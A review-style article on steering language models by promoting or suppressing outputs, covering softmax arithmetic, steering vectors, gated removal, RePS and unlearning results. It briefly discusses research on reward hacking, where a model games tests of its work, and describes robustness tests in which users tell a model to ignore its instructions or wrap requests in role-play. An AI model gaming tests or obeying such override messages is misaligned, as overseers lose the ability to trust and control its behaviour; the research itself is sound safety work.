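# Suppression and Promotion in Steering Language Models

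## What it means to suppress or promote an output

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers shape its behaviour through training, and users shape it through instructions. Researchers can also shape it more directly by changing the numbers inside the network while it runs, which is called steering. Someone may steer a model to bring something into its output, such as a topic, a tone of voice or a readiness to refuse, or to keep something out.

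Promotion makes a word, concept or behaviour more likely, and suppression makes it less likely. Either can come from inside the model or from an outside intervention. For example, training leaves models with parts that lower the scores of particular words. When these parts lower the score of a word the model is about to repeat, researchers call the effect copy suppression. The question is whether steering by suppression carries over to new situations better or worse than steering by promotion. Answering it requires more precise terms, because "suppression" covers several different operations, and a method can pass one test of carrying over and fail another.

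### From scores to words

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write the probability of a response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and all the tokens before it. An intervention that changes one token can therefore change all the tokens after it.

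To arrive at these probabilities the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called the softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Suppose a model is predicting the last word of a sentence about breakfast and has only three candidates: coffee with a logit of 2, tea with 1 and water with 0. The table gives their probabilities before steering and after two interventions of equal size.

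| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Lowering coffee's logit by 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Raising water's logit by 2 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Suppressing "coffee" makes "tea" the most likely output because tea already ranked second. The softmax divides the probability that coffee lost between tea and water in their existing ratio, about 2.7 to 1. Making water the most likely word by suppression alone would require suppressing both coffee and tea, and in a real vocabulary every other token that outranked water, whereas promotion can raise water directly.

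In the same table, coffee still has a probability of 0.42 after the boost to water, twice its probability after direct suppression of the same size. If the only aim is to avoid coffee, suppressing it directly therefore works better than promoting water.

The two interventions can also be compared using log-odds. The log-odds of an event is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it does not. Lowering coffee's logit by 2 lowers its log-odds by exactly 2, from 0.69 to −1.31, and raising water's logit by 2 raises its log-odds by the same amount. The interventions therefore change log-odds by equal and opposite amounts, but not probabilities, because the effect of a given shift on a word's probability depends on its starting probability.

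### Where the scores come from

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in the way most later work does. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

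Attention heads and neurons write most of what is added to the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Neurons are in the feedforward part of each layer. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream by adding a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of the response. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W converts the stream into logits.

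Since all of this writing is addition, the logits split into parts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the sum:

logits = Σ (output of each attention head)·W + Σ (output of each feedforward block)·W + (the initial vector)·W

Every component adds some number to a given token's logit. A head that adds 1.5 to the logit for "coffee" promotes that token, and a head that adds −1.5 suppresses it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that cancel information in the residual stream: neurons whose output weights point against their input weights, and heads that attend mainly to the current token and write back the negative of what they read. They suggested that these components might free space in the stream for other uses, and that some might delete information only under certain conditions.

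As a measure of what a component does, the sum is limited because it counts only direct effects, while a head can also change the input to later layers. It also requires treating layer normalisation as rescaling by a fixed factor, although that factor depends on the whole vector.

### Features and steering vectors

Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations, the vectors that pass through it. These directions are called features. One way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Another is to use labelled examples. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used labelled sentences to find separate directions for past, present and future tense in two models with 7 and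 8 billion parameters. They also found directions for grammatical aspect, which marks whether an action is complete or ongoing. In the larger model, the main axes of tense and aspect were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.02), which suggests that one could change a sentence's tense without changing its aspect.

A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to or subtracts from the activations to change behaviour. Im and Li describe the usual recipe. It takes pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest, for instance the same multiple-choice question followed by the letter of the wanted answer and by the letter of the unwanted one. For each pair one records the activation h⁺ for the positive text and h⁻ for the negative text, and the steering vector is the mean difference:

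v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Im and Li proved that adding this vector brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This result holds on average, and individual prompts can respond quite differently.

Subtracting v moves activations toward the negative examples, so it suppresses one behaviour and promotes its contrast in the same step. How much this matters depends on what the negative examples are. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model games the test of its work instead of doing the work. They contrasted passages where the model decides to hack with passages where it explicitly declines, so the reverse of their vector points toward a specific behaviour, refusing to cheat. Tense has no single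 opposite, because a verb that is not in the past may be in the present or the future. Klerings and colleagues therefore used one vector to remove the original tense and another to introduce the new one.

### Four ways to intervene

Let h be the residual stream at some layer, v a direction of length 1, and α a positive steering strength. The dot product h·v measures how far the activation points toward the concept. The last three columns below give the value of h·v after each operation when α is 4 and h·v starts at 5 (concept present), 0 (absent) or −3 (pointing the other way).

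| Operation | New activation | From 5 | From 0 | From −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αv | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Subtraction | h − αv | 1 | −4 | −7 |
| Projection removal | h − (h·v)v | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gated removal | h − max(0, h·v)v | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Addition inserts the concept whether or not it is relevant to the text, which is usually the purpose. Subtraction is the same operation with a negative strength, so it pushes the activation by the full amount even where the concept is absent, in this case to −4. Projection removal has no strength to set, since it deletes whatever component of the activation lies along v. It does nothing when that component is exactly 0, but it raises a component of −3 to 0, a small push toward the concept it should suppress. Only gated removal leaves the activation unchanged in both cases.

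Klerings and colleagues found that subtracting the original tense while adding a target tense often made steering less effective and less selective. Removing only the projection onto the original tense avoided most of these problems.

A zero reading is a convenient definition of absence, though not always a correct one, because ordinary text may sit well above or below zero along a given direction. Meek and colleagues therefore used a cap, which replaces zero with a threshold τ:

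h − max(0, h·v − τ)v

With τ at 0, the operation is gated removal. With a higher τ, it leaves moderate readings unchanged and reduces only the peaks, which fits the reported observation that the reading along the hacking direction was particularly volatile just before the model hacked.

Gates work for promotion too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other characters it can play, and raises the activation along that direction whenever it drops below a threshold. Meek and colleagues call this operation a floor. *GAPS* (2026) adds a vector toward a wanted concept, but only at neurons whose current activation looks more like the unwanted concept than the wanted one. An experiment that compares gated removal with ungated addition therefore changes both the sign and the gate, and a difference in the results could come from either.

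Some studies also use different operations in training and testing. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering vectors with gated removal as the negative half of the objective. They tested suppression by subtraction, using negative strengths, so their suppression results are evidence about subtraction.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes adding a direction, which tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, from removing it, which tests whether it is necessary. If a model has several directions that can each produce a refusal, adding one may be enough to make it refuse, but removing one leaves the others intact. The paper therefore removes a whole subspace spanned by several directions, with the single direction as a special case. When removal fails on new prompts, one possible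 reason is that it covered too few directions.

Most interventions take place at a middle layer, and the later layers process the altered activation before the model produces any logits. So although the formulas specify the change in h exactly, only an experiment can show how the model's words change.

### What counts as generalizing

A steering method generalizes when it works beyond the examples used to build it. Four tests help assess this, and a method's result on one poorly predicts its results on the others.

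The least demanding test uses new prompts of a familiar kind. Wu and colleagues follow AxBench, a steering benchmark that pairs each concept with ten instructions not used in training. They use five to choose the steering strength and the other five to score it. A second language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero. For suppression, Wu and colleagues replace the concept rating s with 2 − s and rewrite the prompts to elicit the concept, since otherwise there would be little to suppress. Promotion and suppression scores are therefore not on the same scale. A fluent, relevant answer that doesn't mention the concept scores zero for promotion but gets the maximum score for suppression.

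New prompts can also come from a different domain. When Meek and colleagues moved from programming tasks to questions in ordinary language, they kept the vector they had extracted from hacking and declining passages, but chose new thresholds on 91 of the 400 new examples because the activations had a different distribution. Because they changed the thresholds, the result is stronger evidence for the vector than for the complete method with its settings.

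A second test keeps the request but changes its wording or adds pressure from the user. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose one strength for each method in advance and keep it fixed while they wrap the questions in role-play, translate them or encode them. In one case, steering against hallucination had raised the average probability of the correct answer in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 0.59 to 0.78, and role-play lowered it to 0.67. Role-play made almost no difference on a Qwen model, but steering had achieved little on that model to begin with. Wu and colleagues apply more direct pressure, with users who tell the model to ignore its instructions or who fill the prompt with examples of breaking them.

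A third test is whether related behaviours change too. A vector that reduces cheating on programming tasks might also reduce lying, if the two have something in common inside the model. To find out, Meek and colleagues applied their hacking vector, at several positive and negative strengths, while the model wrote short stories in which answering a question honestly would have bad consequences for the main character. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) studies such connections on a larger scale. It steers one behaviour at a time with increasing strength, measures how fast each of 67 behaviours rises or falls, and collects the slopes in a matrix. It also notes that a change in a behaviour is visible only on prompts where the behaviour has a chance to appear, a limitation that applies to every test of suppression.

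The last test is whether the intervention avoids off-target effects, which are changes to behaviour it was not meant to affect. The difference from the test of related behaviours is the intention. A vector against cheating might also reduce lying, which is a welcome extension, or make the model reluctant to answer harmless questions, which is damage. The same matrix of slopes would record both. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define a side effect as the drop from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts, and measure it for fluency, general abilities and safety. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison, and found that the intended effect often persisted when they switched from English to other languages, but the side effects grew, mainly as less relevant and less fluent answers.

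One can't simply subtract the harm of steering from its benefit when the two are measured on different scales. *SteeringSafety* (2025), for example, reports the effect on the target as a share of the improvement that was still possible, and unintended changes elsewhere as raw amounts.

### Three views

One view is that promotion is the better way to steer because it specifies what the model should produce, while suppression leaves that open. Another is that suppression is the better way to keep something out because it acts on the unwanted thing directly and, with a gate, does nothing when that thing is absent. The third is that whether an intervention promotes or suppresses matters less than how likely the behaviour was beforehand, how strong the intervention is and which method is used.

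## The view that promotion is the better way to steer

Supporters of promotion argue that if a model's layers select a word mainly by raising the scores of good candidates, then an intervention that raises scores uses the network's own method, while one that lowers them works against it. They also make the practical argument that suppressing a word doesn't determine which word replaces it.

### How feed-forward layers settle a prediction

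Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the output of a feed-forward block as a sum over its neurons:

FFN(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the fixed vector that neuron i writes, called its value vector, and mᵢ is how strongly the neuron responds to the current input x. The neuron therefore adds mᵢ(e·vᵢ) to a word's logit, where e is the word's vector in the unembedding matrix. Because e·vᵢ doesn't depend on the input, it gives a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary by how much the neuron promotes each word.

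To test whether these rankings reflect recognisable concepts, graduate students read the 30 top words for 280 value vectors from two models, GPT-2 and a 16-layer model called WikiLM. In WikiLM, 55% of the top words belonged to a recognisable concept, against 23% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. The students did not read the bottom of each ranking, where the words a vector suppresses would be, so this part of the study could only find concepts that neurons promote.

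In the second part, Geva and colleagues measured both positive and negative contributions. They ran 2,000 unseen text samples through the models and recorded the leading word before and after each feed-forward block. They collected cases where the model's final prediction rose to first place and stayed there, and cases where a leading word fell behind others. For each case, they measured how much the ten neurons with the largest contributions raised or lowered that word's logit. The table gives the averages.

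| Model | What happened to the word | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Rose to first place and stayed | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Fell from first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | Rose to first place and stayed | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Fell from first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

The words that fell had mean scores close to zero, with pushes of similar size in both directions. If blocks worked by eliminating words, those scores should have been clearly negative. The words that rose had a few strong pushes upward. Geva and colleagues concluded that a leading word usually loses its place because another word overtakes it.

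The evidence is better for GPT-2 than for WikiLM, where even the winning words had a mean near zero. The evidence also covers only a small part of each block, because the ten largest contributors typically made up about 5% of the total contribution and some 4,000 other neurons made up the rest. An average push of −0.001 from each of those neurons would round to zero at the two decimals reported, but together these pushes would add up to about −4, as large as the strongest single push on a falling word.

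The sign of a score is also hard to interpret, because the softmax ignores any amount added equally to every logit. In the breakfast example, raising water's logit by 2 gives the same probabilities as lowering coffee's and tea's by 2 each. In GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, promoting one token is equivalent to suppressing the 50,256 others by the same amount. A word with a positive score can even lose probability if other words have higher scores. Geva and colleagues' finding is therefore that these blocks tend to make a change by changing the logits of a few words by a large amount.

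The pattern did not hold near the output. In the last two of GPT-2's 24 layers and the last three of WikiLM's 16, some dominant neurons sharply lowered the leading word's score. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to less than 2% of the value vectors. These vectors promote either rare words or very common ones and are active mostly on easy predictions, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Their study did not cover attention heads. Researchers have since found neurons whose main effect is suppression.

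Even a complete account of how a block normally works would not show that promotion is the better way to steer, because a network that predicts by promotion might still respond well when someone lowers a score from outside.

### What replaces a suppressed output

The argument from the missing replacement is based on the breakfast example, where suppressing "coffee" produced "tea" because the model already ranked "tea" next. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works inside.

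Languages make a good test because the replacement is easy to recognise. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond mainly to one language, and switched them off while the model answered 70 English questions. With the English neurons off, a few answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons off as well, the replacements were mostly Russian. With the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese neurons also off, they were Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Some answers still came out in English. The order of replacements reflects the model's own tendencies, and the experimenters did not choose it.

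They then asked the model six short questions in each of 21 languages and tried to make it answer in a different, chosen language. Adding the target language's typical activation to that language's neurons worked 43.3% of the time. When they also set the source language's neurons to zero or slightly below, the rate rose to 55.4%. A steering vector built from mean differences improved in the same way, from 37.5% to 51.2%. This supports the view that promotion sets the output language, but it also counts against using promotion alone, since the source language was still interfering.

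A model may also have no usable second choice. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports a related experiment on Llama 3 8B that switched off the neurons that move the model's internal representation toward the output language. The model produced gibberish for many inputs and only sometimes produced coherent text in another language.

Subtracting a concept also promotes whatever lies opposite it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing suppressed publishing words as intended, but promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", whose vectors happened to point the other way. Gated removal avoids this unwanted promotion, but still doesn't specify what replaces the concept.

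The same problem appears in unlearning, where developers train a model to forget something. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and had to forget the facts about 20 of them. One existing method lowers the probability of the old answers while training on the remaining authors to protect general ability. The model forgot well, but its answers about the forgotten authors scored 0.20 out of 1 when a second language model judged whether they were sensible and fitted the question. When Mekala and colleagues added training toward plausible invented answers, the score rose to 0.86, with forgetting about as good as before. Training the model to reply with stock phrases such as "I don't know" gave a score of 0.65.

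The gap was smaller, 0.65 against 0.83, when the model had to forget only 1% of the authors. The better method also pushed down the old answers, so it combines promotion with suppression.

*LUNE* (2025) relies more heavily on the substitute. It makes a model forget a fact by fine-tuning it on a contradiction, such as the claim that the capital of France is Lyon. Unlearning succeeded in 88.5% of cases with explicit contradictions, 78.0% with less clear ones and 65.3% with vague ones. The drawback is that the model learns something false. Mekala and colleagues tried to limit this by training on several alternatives per question, so that the model would not become confident in any one of them.

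However, some of the trouble with negative training comes from the training itself. Suppose one adjusted the logits in the breakfast example directly, with a single gradient step of size 1 against "water". Water's logit would fall by 0.91, but the other logits would rise in proportion to their probabilities, coffee's by 0.67 and tea's by 0.24.

| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
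| After lowering water's logit by 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| After one training step against water | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Tea loses probability although nobody trained against it, and nearly all the probability goes to coffee. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is worse when the suppressed output was already less likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. Steering does not update the weights, so it may not have this problem, and poor results from negative training are only indirect evidence about steering by suppression.

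Choosing a replacement doesn't always make it more likely either. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied preference training, which widens the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a dispreferred response, and found that both can fall in the process. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a more realistic case, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer some refusals over others, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

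Their explanation is that training moves the model along the difference between the two responses' vectors. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, which the subtraction cancels, so the remaining direction can favour a word with the opposite meaning. Removing the most similar pairs from the training data largely prevented the damage. A steering vector is usually also a difference between positive and negative examples, so it could plausibly go wrong in the same way when the examples are too similar.

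In defence of suppression, *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that negative feedback does not need to specify the right answer, because a pretrained model already has reasonable candidates and eliminating errors shifts probability to them. Its main evidence is *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which separately tested rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Rewards alone made the first attempt more accurate but reduced variety, so the model was less likely to find the answer at least once in many attempts. Penalties alone improved results for any number of attempts.

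Wrong answers can also be informative on multiple-choice questions. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) paired a model trained on correct answers with one trained on incorrect answers, and picked the option with the largest difference in log-likelihood between the two. The second model helped most by lowering the scores of plausible wrong answers, which the first was poor at rejecting.

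These results are consistent with the language experiments if the success of suppression depends on how good the model's next choice is. A model that is fairly good at mathematics often has the correct answer among its candidates, and the training procedure checks every attempt, so it can keep penalising errors until the correct answer becomes the most likely one. Someone who switches off English neurons to get Japanese has neither advantage. *Via Negativa* also assumes that errors can be listed one by one while good answers can't, which seems doubtful for open-ended text, where there are countless ways to go wrong. Still, the fact that suppression doesn't specify a replacement is a serious objection only where the model's next choice is bad or a particular output is required.

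### A direct comparison

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared promotion with suppression in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* by steering single dimensions (individual numbers) of an activation vector. Multiplying this vector by a weight matrix gives a sum of the matrix's columns, each weighted by one of these numbers. Changing one number therefore strengthens or weakens one column's contribution, and different columns make different words more likely.

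They steer individual dimensions because neighbouring ones can have opposite effects. Llama 2 7B Chat correctly answered 70.52% of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ test. Steering one whole attention head raised this to 73.70%. Steering a single dimension of that head raised it to 74.53%, while steering some of its other dimensions made the model worse.

To find useful dimensions, Feng and colleagues take up to 1,000 questions and pair each with its correct answer and with an incorrect one. For every dimension they count the share of pairs where the activation is higher with the correct answer, r⁺, and the share where it is lower, r⁻. The dimension's score is the larger of the two. They keep at most 100 of the highest-scoring dimensions and rescale each activation x:

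- if r⁺ is larger, x becomes (1 + αr⁺)x
- otherwise, x becomes (1 − αr⁻)x

The steering strength α is the same for all dimensions, so the more reliable dimensions change more. The change also depends on how active a dimension is for the current input, because the method multiplies the activation instead of adding a constant to it.

For the suppression version, they shrank the lowest-scoring dimensions, multiplying each by a factor between 0.05 and 0.99. They tried different factors and different numbers of dimensions, up to 99.95% of the total, and reported the best result. Besides BoolQ, the comparison used COPA, in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect, and WinoGrande, in which it picks which of two nouns fits a sentence.

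| | BoolQ | COPA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 3,270 | 500 | 1,267 |
| No steering | 70.52% | 70.8% | 50.91% |
| Suppression | 73.36% | 71.6% | 53.12% |
| Promotion | 75.57% | 82.8% | 53.28% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that promotion consistently does better, and cite Geva and colleagues to explain why. Promotion's lead is large on COPA, at 56 of 500 questions. On BoolQ it is about 72 of 3,270, and suppression achieved more than half of promotion's improvement. On WinoGrande it is two questions, which is no real difference. These promotion results come from the version that steers feed-forward blocks. The version that steers attention heads did better on BoolQ, at 76.27%, but reached only 75.4% on COPA, and its 52.80% on WinoGrande was below suppression.

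A larger problem is that the two methods act on different dimensions. One changes those that best separate correct from incorrect answers, and the other changes those that separate them worst. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, most of the improvement depended on picking the right dimensions. Average accuracy over five tasks was 78.21% without steering, 79.08% when Feng and colleagues applied their method to random dimensions, and 83.96% when they used the highest-scoring ones. The number of dimensions matters too. On COPA, the promotion method's accuracy fell from 82.8% with fewer than 100 dimensions to 73.2% with 500, and with 1,000 it was no better than without steering.

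The promotion method isn't purely promotion either. It applies a negative adjustment to dimensions that are usually lower for correct answers, and the best values of α in the main experiments ranged from 8 to 100. With α at 10 and r⁻ at 0.8, the formula multiplies the activation by −7, which flips its sign and makes its magnitude seven times larger. The suppression method never changes a sign. Even a positive adjustment can be hard to classify. If a dimension is −1 for correct answers and −2 for incorrect ones, it counts as higher for correct answers, but the formula makes both values more negative.

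The experiment compares strong changes, in either direction, to a few informative dimensions with mild shrinking of uninformative ones. A fairer test would use the same informative dimensions throughout, strengthening those that favour the correct answer in one run and weakening those that favour the incorrect answer in another.

The choice of tasks also favours promotion. Each question has one correct answer, and a model gets no credit for avoiding the incorrect one unless it gives the correct one. But the questions have only two options, so a method that really suppressed the incorrect answer would leave an obvious replacement. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about the missing-replacement problem.

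It also gives little evidence about whether the method carries over to new situations. The test questions were new but came from the same datasets as the pairs used to choose the dimensions. Feng and colleagues found that different tasks shared very few of the selected dimensions, and they chose α and the number of dimensions separately for each task. A new task would probably require repeating the search.

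### When the aim is to keep something out

When the target is known, the evidence favours including promotion. Gurgurov and colleagues needed it to choose a language, and Mekala and colleagues needed it to get sensible answers after unlearning. In both cases, the best method also suppressed the competing output.

Promotion can work even without a single target, as when someone wants to keep toxic language out and almost any polite continuation will do. Geva and colleagues showed this with GPT-2. They spent under five minutes looking through the value vectors for ones whose top words were safe or courteous, such as "thank", "peaceful" and "respectful". They then set the response strength of ten of these to a constant high value and gave the model 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to produce extremely toxic text. The table includes two suppression methods for comparison. A word filter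 blocks a list of banned words, and self-debiasing lowers the probability of words that become more likely when the prompt is altered to encourage toxicity.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors with low automatic toxicity scores | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not reported |

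The hand-picked vectors beat both suppression methods, though they somewhat increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text. But ten vectors picked at random from those that an automatic classifier rated as harmless did worse than both suppression methods. Evidently, the promoted words had to be harmless and also compete with toxic words where those would appear, and a person had to judge which words would do this.

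Both suppression methods also act on word probabilities at the output, while the promotion method acts inside the network. Geva and colleagues did not try turning down the value vectors that favour toxic words, which would have been the closest counterpart to their promotion method. Feng and colleagues' method reduced toxicity more than most other steering methods they tried, but they too did not test suppression inside the network on toxicity. They ran the suppression version of their method only on the three question-answering tasks.

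## The view that suppression is the better way to keep something out

Geva and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic by promoting courteous words, but someone first had to find words that would compete with the toxic ones. Supporters of suppression see this as an unnecessary step. If a company wants its assistant never to mention a competitor, for example, the assistant doesn't have to say anything in particular instead, and in most conversations the competitor wouldn't come up anyway. It seems simpler to suppress the competitor's name directly, and only where it would otherwise appear.

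In principle, gated removal leaves an activation alone unless it points toward the concept. If the concept is a competitor that comes up in one conversation in a thousand, a constant push toward other topics alters all thousand, while an accurate gate alters only the one. Gated removal also matches the size of the correction to the activation. If a persistent user drives the reading along the concept's direction up to 9, subtracting a fixed 4 leaves it at 5, while gated removal brings it to 0.

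Supporters also argue that suppression may be harder to override than the usual alternative, a written instruction. An instruction never to mention the competitor puts the competitor's name into the model's context, and a user can contradict the instruction in a later message. A steering vector adds no text for the user to contradict, though users may still be able to override it with prompts that make the concept more active.

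### How RePS trains a vector

Wu and colleagues developed Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which builds gated removal into the training of steering vectors. For each concept, they collected 72 instructions, each with an ordinary answer y and an answer yᶜ that incorporates the concept. For example, one instruction is a question about what a fixed asset is in finance, and the concept is biochemical compounds. The ordinary answer mentions property and machinery, while the other compares a fixed asset to a protein. Training adjusts only a vector w, not the model's weights.

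The positive half of the training adds w to the activations, with a strength drawn at random from a fixed set, and compares how likely the two answers have become:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ) − (1/|y|) log p(y)

Here p is the probability under the steered model, given the instruction, and |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. Dividing by length keeps long answers from losing just because they are long. The negative half applies gated removal instead and prefers the ordinary answer:

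h becomes h − max(0, h·w) w/‖w‖²

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log p(y) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ)

Dividing by ‖w‖² is necessary because w need not have length 1. Training minimises −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. This loss is small when adding w favours the answer with the concept and removing w favours the answer without it.

The two halves differ in their weights, which depend on the unsteered probabilities p₀:

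β⁺ = max(log p₀(y) − log p₀(yᶜ), 1)

β⁻ = max(log p₀(yᶜ) − log p₀(y), 1)

Suppose the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −40 and the biochemical one −100. Then β⁺ is 60 and β⁻ is 1. Promotion has to produce an answer that is very unlikely under the unsteered model, so RePS gives that answer a large weight. Suppression only has to restore the answer the model would have given without steering.

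Promotion and suppression also use different operations, since adding a direction requires a chosen strength and removing it doesn't. RePS scores an answer by running it through the model token by token. The gate opens in the answer about proteins, where the concept is present, but should mostly stay shut in the answer about machinery. Training therefore favours a direction whose removal makes the protein answer less likely and has little effect on the machinery answer.

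An earlier method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), treated promotion and suppression symmetrically. It multiplied one vector by a number between −1 and 1 and swapped the preferred answer when the sign changed. It also compared each answer's probability with its probability in the unsteered model, which tends to keep the steered model close to the original. Wu and colleagues dropped this comparison because the original model would hardly ever give the answers they wanted to promote. In their promotion tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, BiPO vectors scored between 0.17 and 0.22 out of 2, and RePS vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.89. Because the methods differ in several ways, these scores don't show how much of the gap comes from RePS treating promotion and suppression differently.

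The training data contains no instructions to include the concept. Wu and colleagues tried adding pairs in which the prompt has such an instruction and the preferred answer leaves the concept out, but dropped them after comparing results on a small development set. They later tested suppression on prompts that do tell the model to include the concept, a kind of prompt the vector had not been trained on.

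### Why promotion and suppression scores are not comparable

The main tests use the AxBench score, the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept (c), relevance (r) and fluency (f):

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The harmonic mean matters most for suppression, where the concept rating is inverted. Gibberish rarely mentions the concept, so it would still get credit under an ordinary average.

The table gives the results for Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters over 100 concepts. The written prompt is an instruction that a language model composed for each concept.

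| | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion, written prompt | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Promotion, RePS vector | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Suppression, written prompt | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Suppression, RePS vector | 1.035 | 1.031 |

When the user applies no pressure, a written instruction keeps a concept out better than steering by suppression does, which weakens the case for suppression in ordinary use.

The table doesn't show that RePS promotes better than it suppresses, because the inverted rating puts the two scores on different scales. The starting points differ too. The promotion test uses instructions unrelated to the concept, so an unsteered model would score close to 0. The suppression test uses instructions that request the concept, so an unsteered model would earn points whenever it failed to comply. Wu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include an unsteered model, so we can't tell how many of the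 points come from steering.

The order of the scores isn't stable. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, steered at layer 10, the same method scored 0.756 for promotion and 1.205 for suppression, which would make suppression look much better. One possible reason is the length of the answers, which Wu and colleagues capped at 128 tokens for Gemma 2 and 768 for Gemma 3. A longer answer leaves more room for the concept to appear, which can help promotion and hurt suppression.

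Promotion and suppression are scored on different scales, so a rough way to compare them is to measure each vector against the written prompt in the same test. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the RePS vector reaches 83% of the prompt's score for promotion and 80% for suppression. On the larger model, it reaches 82% for both. By this measure, neither promotion nor suppression has a clear advantage, although the percentages are still not quite equivalent because the scales differ.

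Wu and colleagues also tested vectors trained only to make answers with the concept more likely, and subtracted them to suppress it. These vectors scored slightly above RePS on Gemma 2 and about 0.1 below it on Gemma 3, at 0.912 and 0.940. Most of the suppression therefore seems to come from reversing a vector that promotes the concept, without any training in suppression.

These tests also applied the RePS vector by subtraction, so they don't test the main argument for a gate. For promotion, Wu and colleagues did try several gates, including one that adds the vector only where a detector finds too little of the concept, and gained almost nothing. They also found that RePS vectors are worse at detecting a concept in text than vectors trained without preferences. This could be a problem for gated removal, because the same reading along the vector determines when the gate opens.

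### When users try to override the rule

The evidence for suppression is stronger when the user tries to counteract the steering. Wu and colleagues trained vectors for 20 rules, such as using only capital letters or including at least four hashtags, and used the vectors to stop the model from following those rules. Simple programs checked whether each answer followed the rule. They attacked the suppression with a user message that told the model to follow the rule and ignore any instruction against it. They had chosen the steering strengths without the attack, so the attack tested whether those strengths still worked.

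| | 12B, no attack | 12B, attack | 27B, no attack | 27B, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the question | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| Prompt after the question | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

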